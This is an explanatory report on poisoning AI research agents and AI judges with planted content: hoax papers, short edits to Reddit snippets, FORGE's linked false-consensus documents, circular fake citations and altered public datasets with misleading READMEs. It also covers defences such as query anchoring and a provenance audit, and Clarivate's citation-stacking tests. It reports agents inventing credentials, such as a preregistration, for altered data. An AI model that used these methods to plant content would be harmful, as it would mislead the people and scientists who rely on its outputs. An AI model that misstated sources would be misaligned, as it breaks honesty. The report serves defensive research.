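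Both attacks rely on assumptions that favor the attacker, who knows the question and can put documents straight into the collection. In the *CamoDocs* tests, the attacker planted ten documents for every question. On the open web, a planted page has to compete with everything else on the subject. A research agent also writes its own queries over several rounds, so an outsider can't know their wording in advance.

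### A disease that doesn't exist

In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania to see whether AI chatbots would repeat it. They published two posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), went up on April 26 under invented names. It reports a program that detects the disease with 92% accuracy, and adds that this is impressive because "this entire paper is made up". Its acknowledgments include a professor at Starfleet Academy, for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise.

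The second paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), followed on May 6. It describes a trial in which "made-up individuals" sat in front of a blue lamp for a month, but the stated wavelengths, 500 to 700 nanometres, are those of green to red light.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how chatbots then responded, citing an April 2026 report in *Nature* by Chris Stokel-Walker. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini put it down to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids.

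The team had invented the disease name "bixonimania", so when a question used it, a search could find only the team's own texts and anything that repeated them. Questions about symptoms were a harder test, because the planted texts had to compete with genuine medical pages. Smithsonian magazine doesn't give a success rate for either kind of question.

The jokes would have alerted most people who read the papers, but an AI system often retrieves only an extract. Neither abstract mentions the hoax. The first paper's admission is in the results section and the Starfleet professor appears in the acknowledgements, so a search that returned only the abstract or the introduction would have missed both.

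It is unclear whether the chatbots found the texts by searching or had learned them in training. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in a model through training. But if the April date is right, searching is more likely, since companies rarely train and release a model within weeks. The first preprint had also been online for less than a week by the end of April, so the blog posts alone may have been enough to influence the chatbots.

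The papers' reference lists also made it look as if several other groups had studied the disease. The first paper cites a page on the team's own Medium account as the work of a "Bixonimania Research Foundation". The second lists three earlier articles with bixonimania in their titles, none of which can be real.

At least one group of real doctors repeated the claim. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, examined 250 patients at a hospital in India who had dark circles under their eyes. Their article in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, "linked to blue light exposure". The claim fit their finding that patients with severe dark circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases.

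*Cureus* retracted the article on March 30, 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The preprint server withdrew the trial by Izgubljenovic and colleagues on April 10, nearly two years after posting it and three days after the *Nature* report. Until then, an AI evaluator that looked up bixonimania could find a genuine hospital study that treated the condition as real. Several chatbots began giving correct answers after the publicity, perhaps only because their searches now found articles about the hoax.

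### Thirteen words on a popular page

A search for "bixonimania" turned up no competing pages. For popular subjects, an attacker can avoid competing for a high rank by adding text to a page that AI systems already retrieve. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), of Cornell Tech, tested this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They posted the paper on May 22, 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend*.

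The researchers gave three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract, choosing a restaurant or buying cryptocurrency. Between 17% and 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The agents often retrieved the same page for different questions. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products. Someone who adds text to such a page can therefore get it retrieved without knowing how a question will be worded.

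To test the effect without changing any real page, the researchers intercepted the agents' search results. Whenever a search returned the chosen page, their program added about 13 words to its snippet, which was normally about 25 words long. The added words recommended something that doesn't exist, such as a fictitious Mexican restaurant in Austin. The researchers then checked whether the finished report mentioned it:

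| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report mentioned the fake, once returned | Report mentioned the fake, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The study's headline figure of 38 to 51%, shown in the middle column, covers only runs in which the search returned the altered page. Over all runs, the fake appeared in 22 to 37% of reports. Altering three pages instead of one raised this to between 33 and 46%.

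The attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads. The planted passage was longer in this test, about 130 words, but still made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved. When a search returned the passage, 30% to 53% of reports mentioned the fake.

Success rates varied widely by subject. After retrieval, a made-up alternative to a roadside assistance company got into 45 to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but a made-up cryptocurrency got into at most 30%. Search Engine Land described one successful case, in which Co-STORM presented "BananaCoin" as an emerging long-term investment.

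On two topics about supplements, the agents almost never retrieved the same user-written page twice, apparently because official health sites dominated the results. The researchers later tried 460 questions adapted from Reddit forums about supplements and other substances with little evidence behind them. Co-STORM received the planted text for 21.5% of these questions and mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. A question about a licensed blood-pressure drug is probably closer to the two supplement topics than to the Reddit questions, because health agencies and journals have written about the drug at length.

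Several conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers chose which pages to alter by looking at the agents' searches, which an outsider can't see. They put the planted words directly into the snippet, whereas a real search engine selects which part of a page to show. No moderator could delete the text, and all three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. However, the planted words always came last, which put the attacker at a disadvantage.

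The researchers only counted citations for commercial research agents, because attacking them would have meant posting falsehoods on the live web. About 12% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports led to user-written pages, compared with 3 out of 748 for OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent therefore seems far less exposed to text planted on such pages, unless it reads them without citing them. There is some evidence that people are already trying the attack. After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit forums about supplements reported attempts to plant text for AI systems and changed their rules.

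Planted documents can get something mentioned more easily than they can change a verdict. The fictitious restaurant appeared in a list alongside real ones, and nothing in the other sources contradicted it. An AI judge deciding whether a drug works must choose between the planted claim and any evidence against it.

### Making one source look like five

A coordinated set of documents may tip that choice by creating a false consensus, as a citation cartel does. Agreement between independent sources is good evidence. Say a judge initially thinks the drug is as likely to work as not, and each favourable report doubles the odds. Five independent reports raise the odds from 1:1 to 2⁵:1, or 32:1, which is a probability of 97%. If one person wrote all five, they deserve no more weight than one report, which would give odds of 2:1, or 67%. But the judge sees five titles and five web addresses, with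 no sign that they share an author.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) built such sets for an attack called *FORGE*. Each document argues step by step from an uncontroversial starting point to one claim, and treats the conclusions of the earlier documents as established findings. The last document presents the false story as the conclusion that all this research converges on. An agent that retrieves several of them finds what looks like a small field of research with consistent results.

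The team tested the attack on gpt-researcher, an open-source research agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. They prepared five documents for each of 25 questions. For every search, they mixed planted documents with real web results and ranked them all by keywords and embeddings. They kept only as many documents as the web search had returned, so a planted document had to displace a real one to be read.

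Simply counting affected reports would treat one false detail the same as a report that is false from start to finish, so the researchers devised a severity score, PRISM. A language model extracts 30 claims from the report and marks those that match a claim in the planted documents. It also sorts all 30 into types, which have different weights:

| Type of claim | Weight |
|---|---|
| Factual: a statement that a reader can check | 4 |
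| Prescriptive: what people should do | 5 |
| Evaluative: which of two things is better | 6 |
| Causal: why something happens | 7 |
| Framing: how to look at the whole subject | 8 |

PRISM = total weight of the matching claims ÷ total weight of all 30 claims

If a report has ten factual claims and five of each of the other four types, the total weight is 40 + 25 + 30 + 35 + 40 = 170. If three factual, two causal and two framing claims match, their weight is 12 + 14 + 16 = 42, and the score is 42/170, or 24.7%. An unweighted count would give 7/30, or 23.3%. The researchers chose the weights themselves, but several other weightings led to the same general conclusions.

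With five planted documents, the average score was 26.4%, meaning that about a quarter of a typical report's claims, by weight, matched the planted documents, not that a quarter of the reports were affected. Forecasts of future trends scored highest, at 35.1%. Comparisons of methods scored lowest, at 14.2%, perhaps because an agent is harder to steer in one direction when it has to compare two options.

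### How much does coordination add?

Pan and colleagues conclude that isolated documents are weak and that the attack depends on a linked set. Averaged across question types, their scores are about 12.6% with one planted document and 15.8% with two. A single document had less than half the effect of five, but more than a fifth. The comparison also favours larger sets, because the program drew ten claims from each planted document, so with five documents the report had fifty claims it could match by chance.

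A fairer test kept the number of documents at five and changed only how the researchers wrote them. It covered ten of the 25 questions:

| Five planted documents | PRISM |
|---|---|
| Bare claims, with no argument and no links between documents | 20.6% |
| Each document argues for its claim, but there are no links | 27.9% |
| Full *FORGE* set, with arguments and links | 38.5% |
| PoisonedRAG | 23.0% |
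| AuthChain, which adds signs of authority | 18.8% |

Linking the documents added 10.6 percentage points, and giving each one an argument added 7.3. The full set scored much higher here than the 26.4% in the main test, so these ten questions seem to have been easier targets than the rest.

The researchers list a PRISM score of 0 for reports without an attack, but only because there are no planted documents for the claims to match. Planted documents that start from uncontroversial premises probably share some claims with an honest report, so an honest report compared with them would probably score above 0. A better control would measure that score and subtract it from the scores of the attacked reports. Two people rechecked 300 of the program's decisions and agreed with 95% of them, so it is unlikely that most of the matches are mistakes.

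### Changing what the agent looks for

A research agent uses what it has already read to decide what to search for next, so a document retrieved early can influence the rest of the investigation. In one *FORGE* example, the agent researched the current status of commercial nuclear fusion. The planted documents falsely claimed that the usual approach, which confines hot gas with magnets, had failed, and that sonofusion, which uses sound waves, was replacing it. After retrieving some of them, the agent decided to investigate sonofusion. Searching for that subject favoured the planted documents, which made up 86% of what the agent retrieved, and its report scored 48.5%.

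The researchers separated this effect from the simple effect of having more planted documents to read. They saved the agent's search plans from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. They then replayed each plan with either one or five planted documents available:

| | One document available | Five documents available |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from a run with one document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
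| Plan from a run with five documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the first plan, four more planted documents made no difference, because the agent wasn't looking for what they discussed. Changing only the plan added 8.7 points. The same five-document setting scored 26.4% in the main test, so differences of about three points may be chance, but 8.7 points is much larger.

More rounds of research didn't raise the score, which stayed between 13% and 16% with three planted documents. But the false material tended to appear as interpretation in short investigations and as plain fact in longer ones. A two-round report on industrial policy attributed the planted story to named economic theories, while a four-round report on the same question presented it as mechanisms and measurements. Readers are less likely to question a measurement than an unfamiliar theory.

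The researchers' defence, Root Query Anchoring, protects the search plan by showing the agent the original question again each time it draws lessons from its reading or chooses what to look up next. This makes the agent less likely to drift towards sonofusion. On the ten-question set, the defence lowered the score from 38.5% to 18.3%. Report quality rose from 0.50 to 0.62 on a standard scale, probably because the reports stayed closer to the subject. In the fusion example, the share of the agent's tasks that followed the planted story fell from 77% to 32%.

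The defence doesn't remove planted documents, so it does little against ones that address the original question directly, such as a false trial of the blood-pressure drug. The attack was weaker on two other open-source research agents, scoring 7.5% on Perplexica and 15.9% on DeerFlow. The defence lowered these scores to 4.0% and 6.6%. Results on both varied widely between questions, partly because Perplexica's stricter filtering sometimes let no planted documents through.

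Pan and colleagues inserted their documents directly into the search results, as the Cornell Tech researchers did. A real search engine considers a site's reputation and age and tries to remove spam. Pan and colleagues therefore call their scores an upper bound for the open web.

### Does authority persuade?

*FORGE* measured how much of a long report matched the planted story. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to an AI judge's work in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, presented at the ACL conference on language technology. They had five models rule on 150 claims from a fact-checking dataset: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. Each model received ten passages per claim, some of which supported the wrong verdict. The researchers measured the share of wrong verdicts, excluding cases where the model declined to answer.

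Without planted passages, 7.9% of the verdicts were wrong. One false passage out of ten raised this to 40.2%, three raised it to 55.8%, and five to 57.9%. The first passage caused most of the increase. This may not conflict with the finding that isolated documents are weak, because the passages in this test always reached the model and directly addressed the claim. A *FORGE* document had to rank high enough to be retrieved, and the first one in each set contained only an opening premise. A single false drug trial is more like the passages in this test than like that premise.

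The researchers also wrote the passages in three styles. Passages in the neutral tone of a news agency led to wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for a formal style with citations and statistics and 36.9% for vague rumours. The researchers had expected the most authoritative style to work best. They suggest that training has taught models to distrust text that is obviously trying to persuade. AuthChain's low score in the *FORGE* test is consistent with this explanation.

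Authority may still help a manipulator. In the experiment described earlier, GPT-4o favoured answers labelled "Expert", but that label came from outside the text, as a journal's name or a citation count does. A planted report may therefore do best if it is written plainly and appears somewhere respectable, though nobody seems to have tested that combination.

In a smaller test, the researchers compared cautious wording, such as "results suggest", with confident wording. Models wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with cautious wording and 6.8% of those with confident wording. For false claims, the wording made little difference. Honest scientists usually write cautiously, so this pattern would put a genuine trial at a disadvantage against an invented one. However, judging from the percentages, the two groups of true claims differ by only about five verdicts.

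Language models make it easy to produce planted documents in bulk, but the results suggest little benefit from using many on a single question, since going from three false passages to five added only about two percentage points. Large numbers would help more in covering many different questions. Even without AI, one person can plant many documents. Zhang and colleagues recall an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history, which went unnoticed for more than a decade until 2022.

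### Fake papers that cite one another in a circle

Fake papers can also waste an agent's tool calls even if it believes none of them. In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues added fake papers to a citation graph of 9,878 real papers from Semantic Scholar, with references that led in a circle. In the simplest case, paper A cites paper B, and paper B cites paper A. An agent that keeps following these references uses up its limit of ten tool calls. A judge that spends half its calls this way might never reach the genuine trial that contradicts a planted one.

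GPT-4o visited at least one fake paper in 95% of runs, Qwen2.5 in 96%, DeepSeek-V3 in 75% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. Llama 3 did so in only 6%, mainly because it rarely followed references. Once an agent had entered a circle, on average more than half of the papers it visited were fake, and the length of the circle hardly mattered. Agents entered a circle 55% of the time when the fake papers looked convincing and 26% of the time when they contained obvious oddities, such as invented journals.

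The team repeated the main tests on five newer models. With five false passages out of ten, the average share of wrong verdicts fell from 58% to 43%:

| Model | Wrong verdicts | Runs that entered a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The newer models still entered the circles in 73% of runs on average, about the same as the older models, excluding Llama 3. They left the circles sooner, and 36% of the papers they visited were fake. The researchers argue that resisting false text and avoiding false links are separate abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fits this view because it gave the fewest wrong verdicts of the newer models but still entered a circle in 58% of runs. In both groups, however, the two models with the fewest wrong verdicts also entered the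 fewest circles, though Llama 3's low figure is weak evidence because it rarely followed references. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better on both tests.

In these experiments, the researchers controlled everything that the agents' search tools returned. Outsiders have less control over the citation graph. They can upload fake papers that cite one another and cite real work, so an agent that looks for papers citing a famous trial could find one of the fakes and follow its references to the others. To reach agents that follow a real paper's references, outsiders would need that paper to cite a fake one, which they normally can't arrange unless they can add references to its Crossref record.

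## False data passed on by honest researchers

Outsiders may find it easier to get honest researchers to cite a false dataset than a fake paper. Researchers often analyse and cite datasets that strangers have posted on public repositories, which are websites for sharing data and code. When a researcher lets an AI agent choose the dataset, the finding may be based on data that no person has looked at.

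Suppose a repository holds patient records from a genuine trial in which the blood-pressure drug had little effect. Someone with a stake in the drug downloads the records, alters the readings so that the drug appears to work, and uploads the new version. A doctor with no connection to this person asks a research agent how well the drug works. The agent finds the altered version, analyses it competently and reports a large benefit, which the doctor publishes. If teams at two other universities do the same, an AI judge will later find three papers that agree, although all three used the same altered file.

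Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, call this method indirect data poisoning. They contrast it with how tobacco and drug companies used to obtain favourable science by funding the research, hiring writers, recruiting academics to sign the papers and hiding their involvement. In indirect data poisoning, the manipulator only prepares the data, and honest scientists unknowingly do the rest without pay.

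Like authors who give in to an editor's demand for citations, these scientists support a scheme they don't belong to. But the manipulator doesn't need power over them or any contact with them, so there is no letter that could expose the scheme. The altered file must stay public to keep working, though, so anyone can compare it with the original.

### The experiment

The team chose five topics, each with genuine public data, and made two altered versions of the data for each topic. The two versions supported opposite claims:

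| Topic | What the genuine data supported | The two false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | The gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants has hardly changed | The gap has grown since 2021, or has shrunk |
| Fertility in the EU and UK | No strong link with immigration | Rising immigration drives fertility down, or falling immigration does |
| Generative AI and motivation | People feel less motivated on later tasks without the AI | Using AI raises later motivation, or lowers it even more |
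| Traffic stops in Philadelphia | The rate for Black drivers stayed about the same up to 2018 | The rate has fallen since 2018, or has risen |
| Self-driving cars in California | Fewer accidents than human drivers, by a raw count | They are more likely than human drivers to have serious accidents, or less likely |

The researchers changed existing values in some datasets and added invented records to others. They also made up the number of miles driven by self-driving cars. Every altered dataset came with misleading documentation, including a README, the text file that describes a dataset.

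One author altered the data, and another independently wrote the research prompts from descriptions of the topics, so the first didn't know the exact questions. No prompt mentioned a dataset. The minimal prompt was a single sentence asking for research on the topic. The targeted prompt added some guidance on method, and the critical prompt asked for a sceptical analysis that considered competing explanations and sources of bias.

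The research agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination ran five times, for a total of 450 runs (5 topics × 2 versions × 3 prompts × 3 agents × 5 repetitions).

To keep false data off the open web, the team stored it in private repositories on GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. The agents had a search tool that covered all four sites and showed the private repositories as if they were public. They could also search the rest of the internet, but had instructions to use this tool first. The team argues that the tool is unlikely to have distorted the results, because each search returned many datasets and the agents had to choose among them. But on the open web, an agent would have to search the right site to find an altered dataset, so agents might find such datasets less often.

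Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reports and logs. An author scored 45 of the runs by hand and mostly agreed with its scores (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

### How often the false data got through

The agents downloaded the altered data in 379 of the 450 runs (84.22%). In 223 runs (49.56%) the attack fully succeeded, meaning false results entered the report without any caveat about the data. In another 44, false results appeared alongside a caveat or some doubt about the data.

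The agents flagged the manipulation in only 27 of 450 runs (6%). They recognised it as deliberate in four of those and attributed it to an honest mistake in the other 23. On fertility, for example, some agents noticed that the README made unsupported causal claims, but they treated this as a confusion of correlation with causation and didn't ask why anyone had made the claims.

The scoring rules counted a run as a full success if false data reached either the statistics or the conclusion, so some of the reports in the 49.56% may contain false numbers without arguing for the false claim.

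The two opposite versions did about equally well. Counting partial successes, the versions meant to contradict the genuine result succeeded in 60.4% of runs and those meant to exaggerate it in 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that an adversary could manufacture any conclusion it wanted, which slightly overstates the result. In three of the five topics, the genuine data showed no clear trend or link, so both versions contradicted it. The result is therefore better evidence that agents accept a false trend in either direction than that they accept the reverse of a well-established finding.

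The agents differed considerably:

| Agent | Full success for the attack | Manipulation flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 62.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code | 55.3% | 4.7% |
| Codex | 31.3% | 11.3% |

The wording of the prompt mattered too. With the minimal prompt, agents downloaded the altered data in 90.7% of runs and drew a false conclusion in 61.3%. With the critical prompt, these figures fell to 76.7% and 26.7%. Gyevnár and colleagues emphasise the drop in downloads and suggest that retrieval may matter more than reasoning. Some agents used search terms so broad that the altered dataset was hard to find among the results, and others used terms so narrow that they missed it.

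But the drop in downloads explains only part of the drop in false conclusions. If agents had drawn false conclusions from the downloaded data as often as before, the rate would have fallen from 76.7% to only about 52% (76.7% × 61.3 ÷ 90.7). Most of the improvement therefore came after the download. Agents with the critical prompt more often set the data aside, usually because it seemed too weak or unsuitable for the analysis they had to do, and sometimes because it had not been peer reviewed. They weren't reliably better at recognising manipulation. Agents flagged it in 3.3% of runs with the minimal prompt, 8.7% with the targeted prompt and 6.0% with the critical prompt.

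Full success ranged by topic from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation. The researchers point out that the longer prompts on self-driving cars included instructions to examine differences in how companies and agencies report accidents, which encouraged agents to question the data. Research on AI and motivation is new and its findings conflict, so an agent has little reason to find any particular result surprising. In the hiring and traffic datasets, the invented records covered the years after the genuine ones ended, so an agent looking for a recent trend couldn't find a contradiction in the original dataset.

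### Why agents sometimes doubted the genuine data

In some runs, the documentation led an agent that had downloaded both versions of a dataset to question the methods behind the genuine one and accept the altered one. The README for the altered motivation data criticised the original study's methods and described improvements that nobody had made. In honest research, a later dataset that corrects flaws in an earlier one is often better. An agent that believes such documentation has a reason to discard the evidence that could expose the fraud, so finding more sources doesn't necessarily protect it.

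The agents also falsely claimed credentials for the altered data. One reported that a dataset came from a preregistered study, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, although the documentation didn't say so. Another reported that a peer-reviewed paper cited the altered dataset, when the paper cited only the original. Agents often explained surprising results by combining real literature with claims from the README, which made it hard to trace the false part. The team doesn't report how common these errors were.

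Every altered dataset came with misleading documentation, so the experiment can't show how effective false numbers would be on their own. Part of the effect may come from the documentation acting as a planted text.

### The provenance audit

The team then ran another 450 projects to test two defences. All of them used the minimal prompt, which had been the easiest to attack. A third of the runs had no defence. In another third, the agent's standing instructions described an honest, critical and statistically rigorous scientist. The last third combined this persona with a provenance audit, in which the agent had to make five separate checks on a dataset and then give it an overall risk rating:

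- whether credible publications had used or cited it
- whether it had signs of acceptance, such as downloads and stars
- whether simple statistics, such as averages and ranges, looked wrong
- whether it agreed with other datasets on the same subject
- whether someone might have manipulated it to distort results

| | No defence | Scientist persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
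| False results in the report, with or without caveats | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged the manipulation | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

With the persona alone, the attack still fully succeeded in 16.67% of runs. Agents still used the altered data almost as often as before, but more of them added caveats or left the false claim out of their conclusions. In many cases, a reader who skipped the caveats would still have come away with false figures.

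With the audit, no run was a full success. False results still appeared in 13 of the 150 reports, always with a caveat or a partial warning. The agents flagged the altered data in 116 runs (77.33%) and used it in 60 (40%), so in at least 26 runs they used data they had flagged.

The agents also became better at recognising intent. They identified the manipulation as deliberate in 14% of runs with the persona and 58.7% with the audit. They blamed an honest error about equally often with both, in 17% to 19% of runs.

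Comparison with other datasets had the strongest link to an agent's final verdict. A worse score on that check multiplied the odds of a high-risk rating by about 648. The factor was about 145 for statistical anomalies such as impossible values, 33 for publications and 30 for signs of popularity. Factors this large usually mean that a score almost determines the outcome, so their order is more informative than their size. The question about manipulation was a weaker predictor than the dataset comparison, but the researchers suspect it prompted agents to consider fraud as an explanation for the results of the other checks.

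These figures show which checks influenced the agents' ratings, but not how well any one check would work alone, because the team never ran the audit with a check removed. The team also didn't test the audit without the persona. Someone who wanted a shorter audit might reasonably start with the first two checks, comparison and anomalies, but would have to test it.

Different agents also tended to catch different cases. When the researchers counted a dataset as flagged if at least one of the three agents had flagged it, detection rose by 12 percentage points without a defence, 41 with the persona and 19 with the audit. Detection with the audit then reached 96%. False alarms seem rare. The audit advised against using a genuine dataset in three cases (2%), each time because the data had real statistical oddities.

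These results may not apply to medicine, since all five topics are social questions on which experts often disagree. The researchers say that agents may have firmer expectations in medicine and the natural sciences, and that altering such data convincingly takes specialist knowledge. An altered drug trial might be harder to present as genuine, though a good forgery could also be harder to detect. The datasets were all tables, and the researchers expect collections of text or images to be harder both to alter and to check. They also warn that a more capable adversary might combine several attacks, which the audit did not test.

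### The predicted feedback loop

Gyevnár and colleagues expect successful attacks to reinforce themselves. When a scientist publishes a finding based on the altered data, the paper makes the dataset look more credible. More agents then use the dataset, and their findings add to its credibility. In support, the team cites Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, a broader work that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh helped write.

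The experiment measured only the first step, from the altered dataset to the agent's report. No outside scientist had to decide whether to believe or publish a report, and each agent ran in isolation, so none could read an earlier agent's findings. Researchers could test the next step by comparing how agents treat the same dataset with and without published papers that used it.

Some search tools do make such a loop possible. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery*, trained a search tool for NASA datasets on about 38,000 research questions, each paired with a dataset that a relevant paper had cited. In the tool's last stage, a language model can look up papers on the web to help rank the candidates. An outsider would have trouble getting a file into NASA's catalogue, but other tools search more widely. The tool in *Multi-Disciplinary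 Dataset Discovery from Citation-Verified Literature Contexts* (2026) finds datasets through the papers that mention them. On average across its tests, it found 47% of the target datasets, compared with 2.7% for Google Dataset Search. With a tool like this, the first honest researchers to publish a paper using an altered dataset would also make that dataset easier for others to find.

A fuller record of how datasets are used might help break the loop. *Exploring the Social Life of Data* (2026) proposes recording who has used a dataset, for what purpose and with what results, but warns against judging a dataset's trustworthiness by its popularity alone. An agent with that record could see that three papers that agree about the blood-pressure drug all used the same file.

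Human researchers have already lent credibility to dubious data in much this way. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two Kaggle datasets, on stroke and diabetes, with no information about when, where, why or how they were collected. They found 125 studies that had used the data to build models for predicting illness. Review articles cited these models 86 times, and there was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice.

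Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* adds that the data contained thousands of duplicate patients and very few missing values, which is unlikely in real medical records. When critics questioned one of the studies, an author defended the data by citing 25 other articles that had used it. The journal retracted that study in April 2026 because its authors couldn't show where the data came from. Other papers named conflicting sources for the stroke data, including clinics in Bangladesh and the World Health Organization, somewhat as an agent in the experiment invented a preregistration. Adrian Barnett, who worked on the study of the Kaggle data, described a "laundering effect" in which few people check a paper's data once a review has included it. By July, journals had retracted seven articles that used the two datasets (QUT, 2026).

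Nobody has shown that someone planted these datasets to promote a claim. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that synthetic data on its site is legitimate but intended for testing and development, not as primary evidence for medical decisions. The 125 studies don't prove a loop either, because their authors may have found the data independently through Kaggle. But the author who cited 25 earlier articles was clearly treating past use as a sign of quality, the step the prediction depends on.

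There is little evidence on whether AI agents would do the same. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents shared a preprint server for twelve weeks. Chains of citations between their studies were no longer than chance would produce, so the agents did not build long lines of work on one another's findings. But in separate trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Agents might also crowd around a dataset that seemed to be doing well, though these trials didn't test the choice of datasets.

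If the loop does occur, it would mainly weaken the provenance audit's checks for publications and popularity, because each honest paper that used an altered dataset would improve that dataset's results on them. Comparison with other datasets and the search for anomalies, the checks most closely tied to the agents' verdicts, don't depend on reputation. Comparison could still fail if someone uploaded several altered datasets that agreed with one another. The team didn't test that case, because it had only one altered version of each dataset online at a time.

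## Detecting coordinated citation

Coordinated citations are easier to look for than altered data, because a citation raises a count only if an index records it. Index owners, academic researchers and independent investigators search these records for patterns that honest citation rarely produces. Their main difficulty is that small fields, review articles and widely used software can produce the same patterns.

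### Clarivate's tests

Clarivate has the most influence of the index owners because it calculates the impact factor. Each June it publishes new figures in its Journal Citation Reports. It withholds, or "suppresses", the impact factor of any journal whose citations look too distorted by self-citation or citation stacking.

For self-citation, Clarivate calculates how many of the citations in a journal's impact factor come from the journal itself, and how far the journal would fall in its subject category without them. A heart journal that ranks 20th out of 100 with its self-citations and 50th without them has a distortion of 30%. According to Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025), 16 journals failed this test in 2025, and self-citations made up between 49% and 92% of the citations counted in their impact factors.

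In 2020, Clarivate began comparing each journal with others in its own category, and looking at the citations a journal gives as well as those it receives (*Web of Science Journal Citation Reports*, 2020). A guest article for COPE argues that comparison within a category is unlikely to harm small fields unduly. For example, if all library science journals cite themselves heavily because there are few others to cite, none of them should stand out.

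To detect stacking, Clarivate examines how one journal (the donor) cites another (the recipient). It measures the donor's share of the citations counted in the recipient's impact factor. If a heart journal's impact factor is based on 400 citations and 100 come from one donor, that share is 25%. Clarivate also measures how many of the donor's citations to the recipient are to papers from the two years that count towards the impact factor. If the donor cited the heart journal 110 times in total, that is 100 of 110, or 91%. Clarivate also checks the donor's share of the recipient's citations from all years, and looks for individual articles that cite almost nothing except the recipient. New journals are exempt because all their papers are recent.

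Clarivate keeps the exact thresholds secret to prevent gaming. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, estimated them in The Scholarly Kitchen (2017) from the journals suppressed in three editions of the reports. In every stacking case, the donor supplied at least 15% of the citations in the recipient's impact factor, and at least 80% of the donor's citations to the recipient went to papers from the two years the impact factor covers. In every self-citation case, at least half of the counted citations came from the journal itself.

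Davis also found a journal that had stayed below these levels. In 2015, *Solid Earth* supplied 26% of the citations counted in the impact factor of *Land Degradation & Development*, but only 68% of its citations to that journal were to papers from the two years that the impact factor covers. *Land Degradation & Development* also had a self-citation rate of 33%. Self-citation and stacking together more than doubled its impact factor, but neither was extreme enough for suppression. The thresholds for stacking may not have changed much since then. In the two pairs of journals that Clarivate suppressed in 2025, the donor supplied 17% and 31% of the citations in the recipient's impact factor, and 87% and 83% of the donor's citations to the recipient were to papers from the two years covered.

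The number of suppressed journals varies widely from year to year:

| Edition | Journals suppressed |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 |
| 2021 | 10 |
| 2022 | 3 |
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 17 |
| 2025 | 20, including 4 for stacking |
| 2026 | 8 |

The figures up to 2024 come from Retraction Watch (2024), and those for 2025 from Retraction Watch (2025). The 2026 figure comes from *Sesión D5*, a Clarivate training session (Delgado, 2026). Eight journals out of 22,643 is about one in 2,800.

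These numbers are a poor guide to how much manipulation occurs. The peak in 2020 coincided with the new method, and Clarivate said the 2024 rise was partly due to the 7,200 journals it had just added to the reports. The thresholds are also high. Davis has pointed out that a journal could raise its impact factor nearly fivefold, take first place in its category and still escape suppression.

### Disputed suppressions

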